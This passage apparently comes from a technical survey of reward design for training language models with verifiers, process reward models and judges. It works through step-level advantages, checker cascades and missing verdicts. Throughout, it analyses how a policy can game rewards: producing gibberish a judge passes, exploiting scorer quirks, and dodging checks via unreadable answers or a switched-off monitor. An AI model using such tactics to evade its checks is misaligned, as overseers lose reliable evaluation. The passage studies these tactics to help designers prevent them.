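A_ij = (c_ij − mean(c)) / std(c)

Every token in the step gets this advantage. Here are two failed responses with three steps each:

| Response | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
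|---|---|---|---|
| Sound setup, slip at the end | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +1.97, +0.45, −0.90 |
| Wrong approach from the start | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.06, −0.56, −0.90 |

Training reinforces the first two steps of the near miss and discourages the faulty last one. With one score per response, training would reinforce or discourage all three steps together.

### What the invariance result protects against

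*VeriGate* proves that multiplying every sum for a prompt by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change the advantages. The factor and the constant cancel, as HERO's band width does in a uniform group. A policy therefore gains nothing from a habit that raises all the sums equally, such as using the same template in every response. The paper gives this as a reason the method is harder to game than a reward built from the process reward model's total score.

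This protection is limited. GRPO's ordinary advantages have the same property for whole-response scores, so the result can't explain an improvement over a process reward model that also trains the policy through GRPO. Also, a policy usually learns a trick by using it in some responses and not in others, and the responses that use it score higher and get higher advantages. The incentive disappears once every response uses the trick, but by then the policy has learned it.

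The result also doesn't cover a uniform shift in the step scores. Adding 0.1 to every step score raises each sum by 0.1 times the number of steps remaining, including the current one, so early steps in long solutions gain the most. Suppose the scorer gives 0.5 to every step of two failed responses, one with two steps and one with four. The first step of the longer response gets an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16, even though both steps have the same score. When scores are never negative, VeriGate is therefore biased toward more steps. This is a concern because the paper reports that wrong answers with high process scores tended to be longer than other wrong answers. A variant that uses each step's own score instead of the sum avoids this bias but was less accurate.

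### How much VeriGate improves accuracy

All-fail groups were common in the paper's training data. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced no passing response for 45.6% of prompts from the MATH dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter policy produced none for 41.7%. One epoch of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 39.3%. On a harder dataset, DAPO-MATH, the shares stayed near 80% for both models.

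The main runs trained on MATH with groups of eight, using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. This table gives the average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training reward | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Verifier only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | not tested |
| Process scores only, one product per response | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Same product, only in all-fail groups | 26.7 | not tested |
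| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate without the sums | 25.3 | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The paper reports gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures average the relative gain on each test, so tests with low starting accuracy count heavily. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the larger model's 12% gain comes from AIME 2024, where it went from solving two problems out of 30 to solving three. Over two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the smaller model's improvement without a process reward model.

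The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. Optimizing the process scores directly left the smaller model at 10.0%, but using them only in all-fail groups brought it to 26.7%. The step-level advantages added another 1.1 points, so most of the benefit came from limiting the scorer to all-fail groups.

The fixed-weight version, which adds the verdict to every step's score on every prompt, was less successful. Increasing the verdict's weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC. This may be because the number of steps can outweigh the verdict if the scores are still summed. At a weight of 1, a correct four-step solution with step scores of 0.9 totals 7.6, while a wrong ten-step solution with the same step scores totals 9.

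*VeriGate* also tested whether the policies had just learned to exploit the scorer used in training, by grading their responses with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. The policy trained directly on process scores averaged 0.51 from the training scorer but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This suggests that VeriGate's policy exploited the training scorer's quirks less, but the two policies answered these problems correctly about equally often, 1.7% and 1.6% of the time.

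In another experiment, the researchers trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH prompts that it still failed on every attempt after an epoch of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with process scores alone and 24.7% with VeriGate. A process reward model can evidently provide a useful training signal for failed answers. The gate made little difference here, presumably because every answer failed in most groups. Training on these prompts with VeriGate still only matched ordinary GRPO on the full dataset.

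The fallback uses the scorer on the hardest prompts, where it may be least reliable. The paper's process reward model separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

### When the rule can't decide

*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, trains a 27-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web. Rules first check the agent's final answer against the reference for an exact match, equal numbers or equal sets. If they find a match, the reward is 1. Otherwise they return "inconclusive", and a language-model judge compares the answer with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 1. An inconclusive result is a kind of missing verdict, but it differs from a check that never ran because the rules did examine the answer.

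In the paper's formula, the rule gives exact matches full reward without calling the judge, but it can't reject an answer. If the reference is 1912, the rule passes "1912" and sends "nineteen twelve" to the judge, as it should, but it also sends "1913", which a simple comparison could reject. The judge therefore scores every answer that isn't an exact match, and its false positive rate on those answers largely determines how many wrong answers get credit.

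A rule with three outcomes would leave fewer decisions to the judge. It could fail an answer that differs from the reference once both are in the same form, and return "inconclusive" only when it can't put them in the same form. If such a rule correctly failed 60 of 100 wrong answers, a judge with a 10% false positive rate would pass about four of the remaining 40, instead of about ten if it judged all 100. But the designer has to define "the same form" carefully. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°. If a parser ignored the degree sign, it would read the response as 45, and the rule would fail a correct answer.

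The judge's fractional scores can also favor the reference's wording. For example, a group might contain two exact matches, two correct paraphrases that the judge scores at 0.8, and one wrong answer with a score of 0. Without SearchArt's other reward terms, each exact match would get an advantage of +0.75 and each paraphrase only +0.22. Rounding the judge's score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference.

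Since so many rewards depend on the judge, the team built an auditor that looks for unreliable judgments and for attempts to game them. After each experiment, they add newly found tricks to the auditor's instructions. They keep the update only if, among other conditions, the auditor catches at least 95% of known tricks and flags fewer than 5% of normal records. SearchArt's benchmark results reflect its synthetic data, supervised training and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show how much the fallback contributed.

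### A second opinion on rejected answers

A rule-based checker may reject correct answers. Xu and colleagues built a small judge, TinyV, to catch these mistakes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers, including artificial reformattings, and half wrong ones. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs True or False. During training, it is run only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer.

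With TinyV, average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 6% more computation. Almost all of the first model's gain came from HardVerify-Math, where it improved by 10.0 points. Its scores on the other three tests rose or fell by about a point or less. The setup also favored TinyV, because Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems that had produced false negatives.

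Huang and colleagues used a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to review the rule checker's rejections. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The added time was probably greater than TinyV's because the reasoning model writes out its reasoning before deciding. Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that reasons first but dropped it because it was too slow.

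Consulting a second judge may help more where the rule checker is less accurate. On a general-science dataset, the rule checker accepted only 47% of correct answers. Adding a different judge, general-verifier, raised accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond from 41.4% to 45.0%.

Improving a judge's measured accuracy doesn't always improve training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning model to recognize correct answers that the rule had rejected. The share it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its passes that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. Yet the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6% and later collapsed, because it learned to output single symbols and meaningless text that the judge passed. The rule can't prevent this, because the judge decides whether each answer the rule rejects will pass.

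### The error rates of a cascade

A cascade is a rule followed by a judge that reviews its rejections. A correct answer fails only if both the rule and the judge reject it. A wrong answer passes if the rule passes it, or if the rule rejects it and the judge passes it. Writing FN for a false negative rate and FP for a false positive rate, and assuming that the two make errors independently:

- FN of the cascade = FN_rule × FN_judge
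- FP of the cascade = FP_rule + (1 − FP_rule) × FP_judge

So false negatives multiply, while false positives add, apart from a small overlap. Take a rule that passes no wrong answers but rejects 30% of correct ones, and a judge that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones:

| | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Judge alone | 10% | 15% | 0.75 |
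| Cascade | 10% | 4.5% | 0.855 |

Out of 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, the rule passes 700 correct ones and sends the other 1,300 to the judge. The judge accepts 255 of the remaining correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones. The cascade has a higher J than either checker alone, but unlike the rule alone, it accepts some wrong answers.

The cascade raises J only if it rescues a larger share of correct answers than the share of wrong answers it lets through:

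FN_rule × (1 − FN_judge) > (1 − FP_rule) × FP_judge

In this example, the left side is 25.5% and the right side is 10%. The comparison can easily reverse when the rule is already good. In Gupta and Joshi's MATH-500 example, having the language-model verifier review the rule checker's rejections would lower J from 0.90 to about 0.65. The verifier would need a false positive rate below 8.7% to be worth adding. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues didn't report TinyV's false positive rate, so TinyV's effect on J is unknown.

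J also doesn't reflect how much the trade-off depends on prompt difficulty. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge in the table recovers about 26 correct answers and passes 90 wrong ones. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the rule alone would produce no update. With the judge, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one false pass. If there is exactly one, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a real solution. Random false passes partly cancel out over many groups, but consistent leniency doesn't. For example, Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions.

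Nor is the independence assumption safe. Huang and colleagues measured the rule, the reasoning model they used in training, and the cascade on answers from a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each one rejected, along with the rate expected if the errors were independent:

| Dataset | Rule | Judge | Cascade if independent | Actual cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.9 | 22.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
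| DeepScaleR | 6.5 | 22.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| ORZ-Math | 4.7 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12.3 | 27.9 | 3.4 | 9.7 |

The cascade missed two to three times as many correct answers as the formula that assumes independence predicts. Answers in forms that the rule can't handle tend to be hard for the judge too. A designer can avoid this prediction error by measuring the judge's error rates only on answers the rule rejected and using those rates in the formulas, which then don't need to assume independence. If the judge in the worked example missed half of the correct answers the rule rejected instead of 15%, the cascade's false negative rate would be 15% and its J would be 0.75, no better than the judge alone.

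It also matters how many of the answers the judge passes are wrong. Among the answers that the rule rejected but Huang and colleagues' reasoning model passed, 76% were correct on MATH but only 52% on Skywork-OR1.

A correct estimate of J isn't enough to decide whether the trade is worthwhile, because false positives and false negatives may not do equal harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added artificial errors to the rewards of two small models on grade-school mathematics, and false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite for code generation at equal J.

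### Which fallback should run first

A designer who wants both a second opinion and step scores should run the second opinion first, because false negatives can make a group look as if every response failed. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, the rule checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts early in training, but the share was 35% according to language-model labels. So about three in ten apparent all-fail groups contained a correct answer. If the judge recognizes that answer, the group becomes mixed and ordinary GRPO can reinforce it, whereas a process reward model used without the judge may score it below a wrong one.

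The risk depends on the type of answer. Xin found that the correlation between verifier errors on responses to the same prompt was 0.69 for answers with square roots but close to zero for answers with units written as text. When errors are strongly correlated, a rule that rejects one correct answer to a prompt is more likely to reject its other correct answers.

The checker can also be chosen by answer type, instead of sending every rejection to a judge. Xin compared four rule configurations and a 3-billion-parameter judge against human labels, then chose the most accurate checker for each type. The best rule beat the judge on small whole numbers (99.2% against 97.9%) and fractions (98.7% against 95.0%), while the judge was slightly better on other symbolic expressions (96.0% against 94.9%). The combined system was 97.1% accurate on the 55.6% of labelled answers it covered. Xin chose the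 checkers and tested the system on the same labels, so its accuracy on new answers may be lower. In a cascade, this approach would keep wrong numerical answers from reaching the judge, which could pass them by mistake.

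## Setting the weights when the check did not run

A rule that returns "inconclusive" has processed the answer, but often the check produces no result at all. The designer must then choose a reward for the response or leave it out of the update. The best choice depends mainly on whether the policy could have caused the result to be missing.

### Why verdicts go missing

| Cause | Can the policy bring it about? |
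|---|---|
| The prompt has no tests or reference answer | No |
| The sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the program) crashes | Usually not, but a program that uses up all the memory can crash it |
| The check times out | Sometimes, since either an overloaded server or a slow program can be the reason |
| The parser can't read the output | Usually, though the parser may be at fault |
| The response hits the length limit | Yes, though the designer sets the limit |

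A policy can quickly learn to change how often a verdict goes missing. *PAEC* (2026) used a length limit below 8,192 tokens in its training runs, and about a tenth of responses hit the limit at first. That share soon fell and stayed low as the policy adapted. This helped the designer, but a policy could learn to avoid a check in the same way if unchecked responses received higher rewards.

Crashes and timeouts are the hardest to classify. Running a known correct program in the same environment can help. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for C++ programs that gives a positive reward only if the reference program also ran successfully. If the reference crashes too, the environment is probably at fault. If the reference finishes but the response times out on several attempts, the designer can reasonably record a fail.

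Labels for infrastructure faults can still be wrong. In one of the team's tasks, the test program writes a record of twelve pass/fail results, which must be followed by a marker containing a fresh random token. If the test program reports a pass but the record is missing, the system flags an infrastructure error. A broken log would trigger this flag, but a submitted program that ended the test run early might trigger it too.

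Reinforcement learning research outside language models has studied a similar problem, the monitored Markov decision process, in which the environment always produces a reward but a monitor may hide it from the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but the task hasn't changed. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch the monitor on or off with a button, and monitoring carries a penalty. The best policy reaches the goal with the monitor off, because the unseen reward still counts. Language-model training, however, can only use recorded rewards, so the policy learns to increase whatever number the designer substitutes for the missing verdict.

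### Four treatments of the same group

Suppose the reward is 0.7 × verdict + 0.3 × score. In a group of four, one response passed with a score of 0.2, two failed with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the last has a score of 0.8 but no verdict. The designer could count the last response as a fail, drop it, reward it with its score alone, or drop it and give the remaining responses more weight. GRPO's advantages would be:

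| Treatment | Pass, 0.2 | Fail, 0.8 | Fail, 0.4 | No verdict, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | +1.70 | −0.40 | −0.89 | −0.40 |
| Drop it | +1.39 | −0.48 | −0.91 | none |
| Use the score alone | +0.92 | −0.79 | −1.19 | +1.06 |
| Drop it and reweight | +1.74 | −0.60 | −1.14 | none |

(The last row assumes that every check had an 80% chance of running.)

**Counting it as a fail** gives the policy no reason to avoid the check, but it punishes correct responses for faults they didn't cause. If checks go missing at random, this multiplies the verifier's J by the share of checks that ran, because it lowers the pass rates of correct and wrong responses by the same factor. In the earlier worked audit, where J was 0.80 and 4% of the checks timed out, recording random timeouts as fails would only lower J to about 0.77. The harm would be greater if the timeouts mostly hit one kind of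 correct program, such as long ones, because the policy would then learn to avoid writing them.

**Dropping the response** avoids this penalty, but only if the designer removes it before computing the group's average. In the earlier group with three passes and a crashed check, suppose the designer records the crash as zero, computes the advantages, and only then masks that response (excludes its tokens from the update). Each pass then gets an advantage of +0.58, so training would reinforce those three responses just because the fourth one's check crashed.

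To drop a response that had an infrastructure fault, Mishra and colleagues' system gives it the average reward of the group's valid responses. Its advantage is then zero, and the group average doesn't change. If no response in the group is valid, all of them get zero, so the prompt has no effect. But the filled-in rewards reduce the group's standard deviation, and GRPO divides by it, so the valid responses get larger advantages. With two invalid responses in a group of eight, these advantages are about 15% larger than they would be with the two removed. If only two of the eight are valid, the advantages are twice as large. Mishra and colleagues don't test this adjustment separately, and their reported training runs may not have used it.

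Dropping unchecked responses also leaves a mild incentive to avoid the check, because a response that would have failed gets zero advantage instead of a negative advantage. In a simplified model, a policy chooses directly between correct, wrong and unchecked answers. If training drops the unchecked answers, their share grows on average when some, but fewer than half, of the checked answers pass, because they gain part of the probability that wrong answers lose. Their share shrinks when more than half pass, so the effect should matter most on hard prompts.

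**Reweighting** corrects for verdicts that are missing more often for some responses than for others. If short programs always get a verdict and long ones get one only half the time, dropping the responses without verdicts halves the influence of long programs on training. Giving each verdict on a long program a weight of 2 restores that influence. In general, the weight is one divided by the probability that the check runs on that response. When that probability is the same for every response, as in the table, reweighting only makes the whole update larger.

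The choice is simpler when a prompt has no tests, because every response in its group lacks a verdict. The rewards are 0.3 × score if the designer counts every response as a fail, and equal to the score if the designer uses the score alone. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.3, so both treatments give the same advantages. Without that division, using the score alone would give it more than three times as much influence on prompts without tests as it has within a group of fails, so the designer might want to scale it down.

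### Why using the score alone rewards avoiding the check

The third treatment amounts to a rule whose weights depend on the status of the check:

- 0.7 × verdict + 0.3 × score if the check ran
- the score if it did not

It looks sensible, because the scorer takes over only when there is nothing better. But it can give an unchecked response a higher reward than a verified pass:

| Response | Reward |
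|---|---|
| Pass, score 0.8 | 0.94 |
| No verdict, score 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Pass, score 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Fail, score 0.8 | 0.24 |

A response that would fail the check but gets 0.8 from the learned scorer gains 0.56 in reward if the check doesn't run. A policy might get this gain, for instance, by writing a wrong but convincing solution and putting the final answer in a format the parser can't read.

The size of this incentive follows from a short calculation. Let w be the verdict's weight, s the score and q the chance that the response would pass. Its expected reward with the check is wq + (1 − w)s, and without the check it is s. The gain from avoiding the check is therefore

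s − wq − (1 − w)s = w(s − q)

Avoiding the check raises the expected reward whenever the score is higher than the true chance of passing. Lowering w reduces this gain but can't remove it. With a perfectly calibrated scorer, the gain averages zero over all responses with the same score. But among responses that score 0.8, those with some recognizable feature may pass much less than 80% of the time, and the policy can learn to avoid the check on just those. The scorer alone then sets their rewards, so nothing corrects its overconfidence.

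The policy has no incentive to avoid the check if the prompt alone determines whether it runs. Responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, so the policy gains nothing when a whole group is unchecked. *TraPO* (2025) uses different reward rules for problems with and without reference answers, which is safe in this respect because a response can't change whether its problem has one. For problems without a reference answer, methods of this type often treat the policy's most frequent answer as correct.

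### A cap that removes the incentive

To remove the incentive, the designer has to ensure that an unchecked response never earns more than it would be expected to earn with the check. Call its reward u. The condition is

u ≤ wq + (1 − w)s

The designer doesn't know q, which could be as low as zero. The only cap that works for every response is therefore

u ≤ (1 − w)s

With w = 0.7 and a score of 0.8, the cap is 0.24, the same as the reward for a verified fail with that score. So a full guarantee requires counting a missing verdict as a fail, though the response can keep the scorer's part of its reward. In HERO, this would mean putting unchecked responses in the fail band, and with a multiplicative gate, it would mean giving them zero reward.

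A looser cap of 0.7 on unchecked responses would stop them from outranking any verified pass, but a response that is certain to fail and has a score of 0.8 would still gain 0.46 by avoiding the check. Another option is to replace q with the pass rate among the checked responses in the group. If two of seven passed, the cap for a score of 0.8 would be 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.24 = 0.44. This removes the gain for responses that are at least as likely to pass as the others, but a response with that score that is certain to fail would still gain 0.20.

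The strict cap only ensures that a response certain to fail earns the same reward whether or not it is checked. A designer who wants the policy to prefer the check can subtract a little more from the reward for unchecked responses, as Shum and colleagues did with their penalty for unfinished coding attempts. When a verdict is missing for a reason the policy can't cause, such as a failed test server, the cap has no benefit and lowers the reward of correct responses, so it is better to drop the unchecked responses. The designer therefore needs to record why each verdict is missing, and treat unclear causes as ones the policy might control.

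### An estimator that is correct on average

If the designer knows how likely each check is to run, another formula uses the score without biasing the average reward:

estimate = score + (ran / probability of running) × (verdict − score)

Here "ran" is 1 if the check ran and 0 if it did not. An unchecked response gets its score. A checked one gets its score plus an enlarged correction toward the verdict, which makes up for the corrections that other responses missed. With a score of 0.6 and an 80% chance of running:

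| Response | Check runs (80%) | Check doesn't run (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass | 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.8 = 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 1 |
| Would fail | 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.8 = −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.8 × (−0.15) + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0 |

On average, this estimator equals the verifier's verdict, whatever score the learned scorer gives. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) applies this type of estimator to a statistical problem in which a researcher has a model's predictions for many cases but can afford expert labels for only some of them. In one example, the model predicts from X-rays whether patients have an enlarged heart, and radiologists check a random selection. With well-chosen labelling probabilities, the estimates were about as precise as uniform random selection would give with up to nearly three times as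 many labels. Ma and Candès estimate quantities for a whole population and don't test the formula as a training reward.

The score affects how noisy the estimate is. For a given response, the missing checks add a variance of

(verdict − score)² × (1 − h) / h

where h is the probability that the check runs. In the example, this gives standard deviations of 0.2 for a pass and 0.3 for a fail. If the scorer gave passes 0.9 and fails 0.1, both would be 0.05. With a score of 0.6 and only a 10% chance of running, they would be 1.2 and 1.8, larger than the gap between a pass and a fail. So the formula works well when most checks run or the scorer is good, but with few checks and a poor scorer, it produces very noisy updates.

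When a check did not run, the designer can keep the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by using the learned scorer's estimate in place of the missing verdict. An unchecked response with a score of 0.6 then gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6, the same as under the status-dependent rule. The two rules differ only on checked responses. At the same score, a pass gets 0.88 with the fixed weights and 0.95 under the status-dependent rule, while a fail gets 0.18 with the fixed weights and 0.075 under the status-dependent rule. The status-dependent rule's adjustments bring the average reward back to what it would be if every check ran, but only if the assumed probability that a check runs, here 0.8, is correct.

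### When the estimator breaks down

The formula requires the designer to know each response's probability of being checked. Suppose the designer uses 80%, the average over all responses, but the policy learns a style of answer that gets checked only 20% of the time. A wrong answer in this style with a score of 0.6 then gets an average reward of 0.2 × (−0.15) + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.45 instead of 0, so the policy again has an incentive to avoid the check.

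Every response must also have some chance of being checked. If a style of answer always breaks the parser, it is never checked, and we cannot learn whether it is correct by reweighting other responses. A very small chance of being checked is almost as bad, because a single verdict then gets a very large weight. Capping the weights reduces the noise but pulls the average back toward the score.

A third assumption is that, among responses with the same estimated probability, the check is as likely to run on those that would pass as on those that would fail. Timeouts often violate this, because programs with infinite loops are wrong and tend to time out. The score must also be the same whether or not the check ran, so the scorer can't read the test log.

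Even when all of these conditions hold, the estimate matches the verifier's verdict only on average, and that verdict includes false positives and false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, introduces bias because the standard deviation depends on which checks ran. Subtracting the group average does not, so the estimator works better with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

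These conditions are easiest to meet when the designer skips checks on purpose. If a full test suite takes too much compute to run on every response, the designer can run it on a random quarter of them, chosen after the policy has finished writing. Each response then has exactly a 25% chance of being checked, and the policy can't affect that chance. When a crash or an unreadable answer prevents the check, the designer has to estimate the probability, and dropping or capping is usually safer.

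### How existing systems treat gaps

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a neutral treatment with a penalty. The policy examines a logical claim along three paths, arguing that it is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two. If the parser can't read a path, the system sets that path's own rewards to zero and masks its tokens from the path-level update. But the response also loses its reward for correct formatting, as a penalty for breaking the format.

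The zero also stays in the average for that type of path, which has the side effect described earlier. If three responses have a readable path with a reward of 1 and the fourth is unreadable, each readable path gets an advantage of +0.5. This is reasonable for format errors, since readable paths deserve some credit, but it would be a mistake to treat server crashes the same way. If the policy proves neither the claim nor its opposite, Chen and colleagues also don't take this as evidence that the premises leave the question open.

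Other systems leave out whatever they can't check. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a chess model for separate claims in its analysis, such as which piece a move captures or how likely a side is to win. If a type of claim doesn't apply, it is excluded from that response's reward. Suppose three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first is right, the second is wrong and the third doesn't apply. If the designer rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the reward is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. But if the policy could get the second claim excluded by not making it, the reward would rise to 1. The designer should therefore use the chess position to determine which claims apply, wherever possible.

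*VICT* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses verifier evidence to correct an existing advantage. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the correction is zero and the original advantage stands. This is a natural default when the verifier only supplements another reward, but it can still favor agents that avoid a check that would have lowered their advantage.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, take the opposite approach and penalize missing verdicts heavily. They train a judge that decides whether a computer-use agent has completed its task. If the judge is unsure, it can have a second model inspect the application. Its rewards are:

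| Judge's verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty makes guessing better than staying undecided, since even a coin flip after an inspection averages +0.2. The judge also gets −1.0 when the program that supplies the correct label returns no data, which the judge may not have caused. Dropping those cases would remove some noise.

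When Wang and colleagues used the judge to train an agent, 0.4% of its verdicts were undecided, compared with 1.9% for a version of the judge without this training. Its agreement with the true outcomes also rose from 77.8% to 81.4%, so it wasn't just guessing when it would otherwise have been undecided. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the training also taught the judge what to inspect. The agent gets 1 for a verdict of success and 0 for anything else, so an undecided verdict counts as a fail, but this adds little noise because so few verdicts are undecided.

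A response can also keep its default weight when the check gives no verdict. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) train on problems without reference answers by treating the answer with the most votes as correct. A language model writes code to check each response, and a response whose answer matches the code's output gets extra votes. If a verified response gets four votes and an unverified one gets one, an answer that appears four times and is verified three times gets 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 votes, which beats an unverified answer that appears ten times. On the competition test AIME 2024, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%.

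The formulas give one vote to a response whether its code contradicts its answer or returns nothing. This is gentler than counting a missing check as a fail, because the response can still help its answer win. But a contradiction is stronger evidence against an answer than a missing check, so a designer could keep one vote for missing checks and give contradicted answers less.

### Truncated responses

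Truncation, where a response hits the length limit before giving an answer, is the only cause of a missing check for which several teams have compared treatments. They either penalize the response as a fail or mask it from the update. Most of the evidence fits Gupta and Joshi's summary that masking helps at short limits but not at long ones.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested both treatments on mathematics problems while raising the token limit in stages. Masking clearly helped in the first stage, at 8,000 tokens, but training went better without it in the last stage, at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, models trained with masking tended to write longer responses, and the benefit was limited on tasks that needed long reasoning.

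A likely explanation is that responses are cut off for different reasons at different limits. A tight limit cuts off many sound solutions, so penalizing them adds noise. A response that runs past a generous limit is more likely to be stuck. *Part I* found that, for models already trained to follow instructions, a growing share of the overlong responses consisted of endless repetition. Penalizing these responses teaches the policy to stop, while masking them gives it no signal to do so.

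The results from Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, are less clear. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Skywork team didn't use masking because it didn't improve how well performance scaled in later stages, typically at 32,000 tokens. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes the same finding as limited to the first stage, at 8,000 tokens, where its own runs did benefit from masking. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that with a penalty for truncation, overall training accuracy rose, but accuracy among untruncated responses fell sharply for the first 100 steps. The policy was evidently learning to finish in time before it learned to solve more problems. With one of the masks the team tested, accuracy among untruncated responses kept rising.

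A designer could therefore mask truncated responses while the length limit is tight and penalize them once it is generous. Reading a sample of the truncated responses would show which situation applies. If most were still making progress when they were cut off, the limit is too low, and raising it may be better than either treatment.

### How many missing verdicts training can tolerate

A literature search found no experiment that varies the rate of missing verdicts while keeping the rest of training the same. In the closest one, Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) varied how often a second, accurate check ran. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The main verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass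 the main verifier by copying the hint.

When a model was trained with the main verifier alone, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then audited the responses that passed and used the results to make the wrong ones less likely. When they audited every such response, 97.2% of the final model's responses were correct. When they audited a random quarter and weighted each audit by one over its probability of being run, 95.2% were correct, only two percentage points fewer. This is close to a best case, though, because the audits were accurate and random, and the task had one obvious shortcut that a few audits were enough to expose.

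Other experiments vary how many prompts have a reference answer. *DE-Venus* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems with reference answers for none, 10% or all of them. For the problems without answers, it compared seven methods that derive a reward from the policy's own outputs, such as its confidence or its most frequent answer. The best method with 10% of the answers did better than ordinary training with all of them, but this probably overstates what a designer would get by choosing one method in advance. *TraPO* came close to full supervision with 10% of the answers.

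These results suggest that training can work when many prompts lack verdicts, but they don't carry over directly to crashes or unreadable answers. The researchers decided which prompts had answers, so the policy couldn't influence which verdicts were missing, and the substitute reward wasn't a separately trained scorer. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, also fixes which claims have labels before training. Three of its seven rewards need a label. For unlabeled claims, it uses the other four and replaces one of the missing three with a reward based on the policy's most common verdict.

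A direct test would require few resources. A designer could take a training setup in which every check finishes, hide verdicts at random at several rates, and compare the four treatments at each rate. Hiding verdicts only on responses with a feature the policy can learn to produce would show how quickly the policy learns to avoid the check. Gupta and Joshi recommend that authors report the share of invalid responses alongside the verifier's error rates, which would at least show how common the problem is in practice.

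## What random verifier errors do to a combined reward

A check that runs can still return the wrong verdict. Random errors are the easiest to analyze. Their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on its wording, format or length, so a policy can't learn to trigger them. They still weaken the verifier's influence on training, and they do more damage under some combination rules than others.

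### Why the signal shrinks by J

J is the gap in average reward between correct and wrong responses, and only this gap affects training once the algorithm subtracts the group average. With a perfect verifier the gap is 1, so random errors multiply Dr. GRPO's average update by J. The examples below use a false positive rate (FP) of 10% and a false negative rate (FN) of 30%, which give a J of 0.6.

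GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors change too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the factor then becomes

J × σ / σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards with a perfect verifier and σ̃ is the standard deviation with errors. If the policy rarely solves a prompt, false positives add passes, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks the update. False negatives do the same when the policy nearly always succeeds. The formula assumes large groups. For groups of eight, the last column of this table averages over every possible number of passes:

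| Share of responses that are correct | Update relative to a perfect verifier, large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
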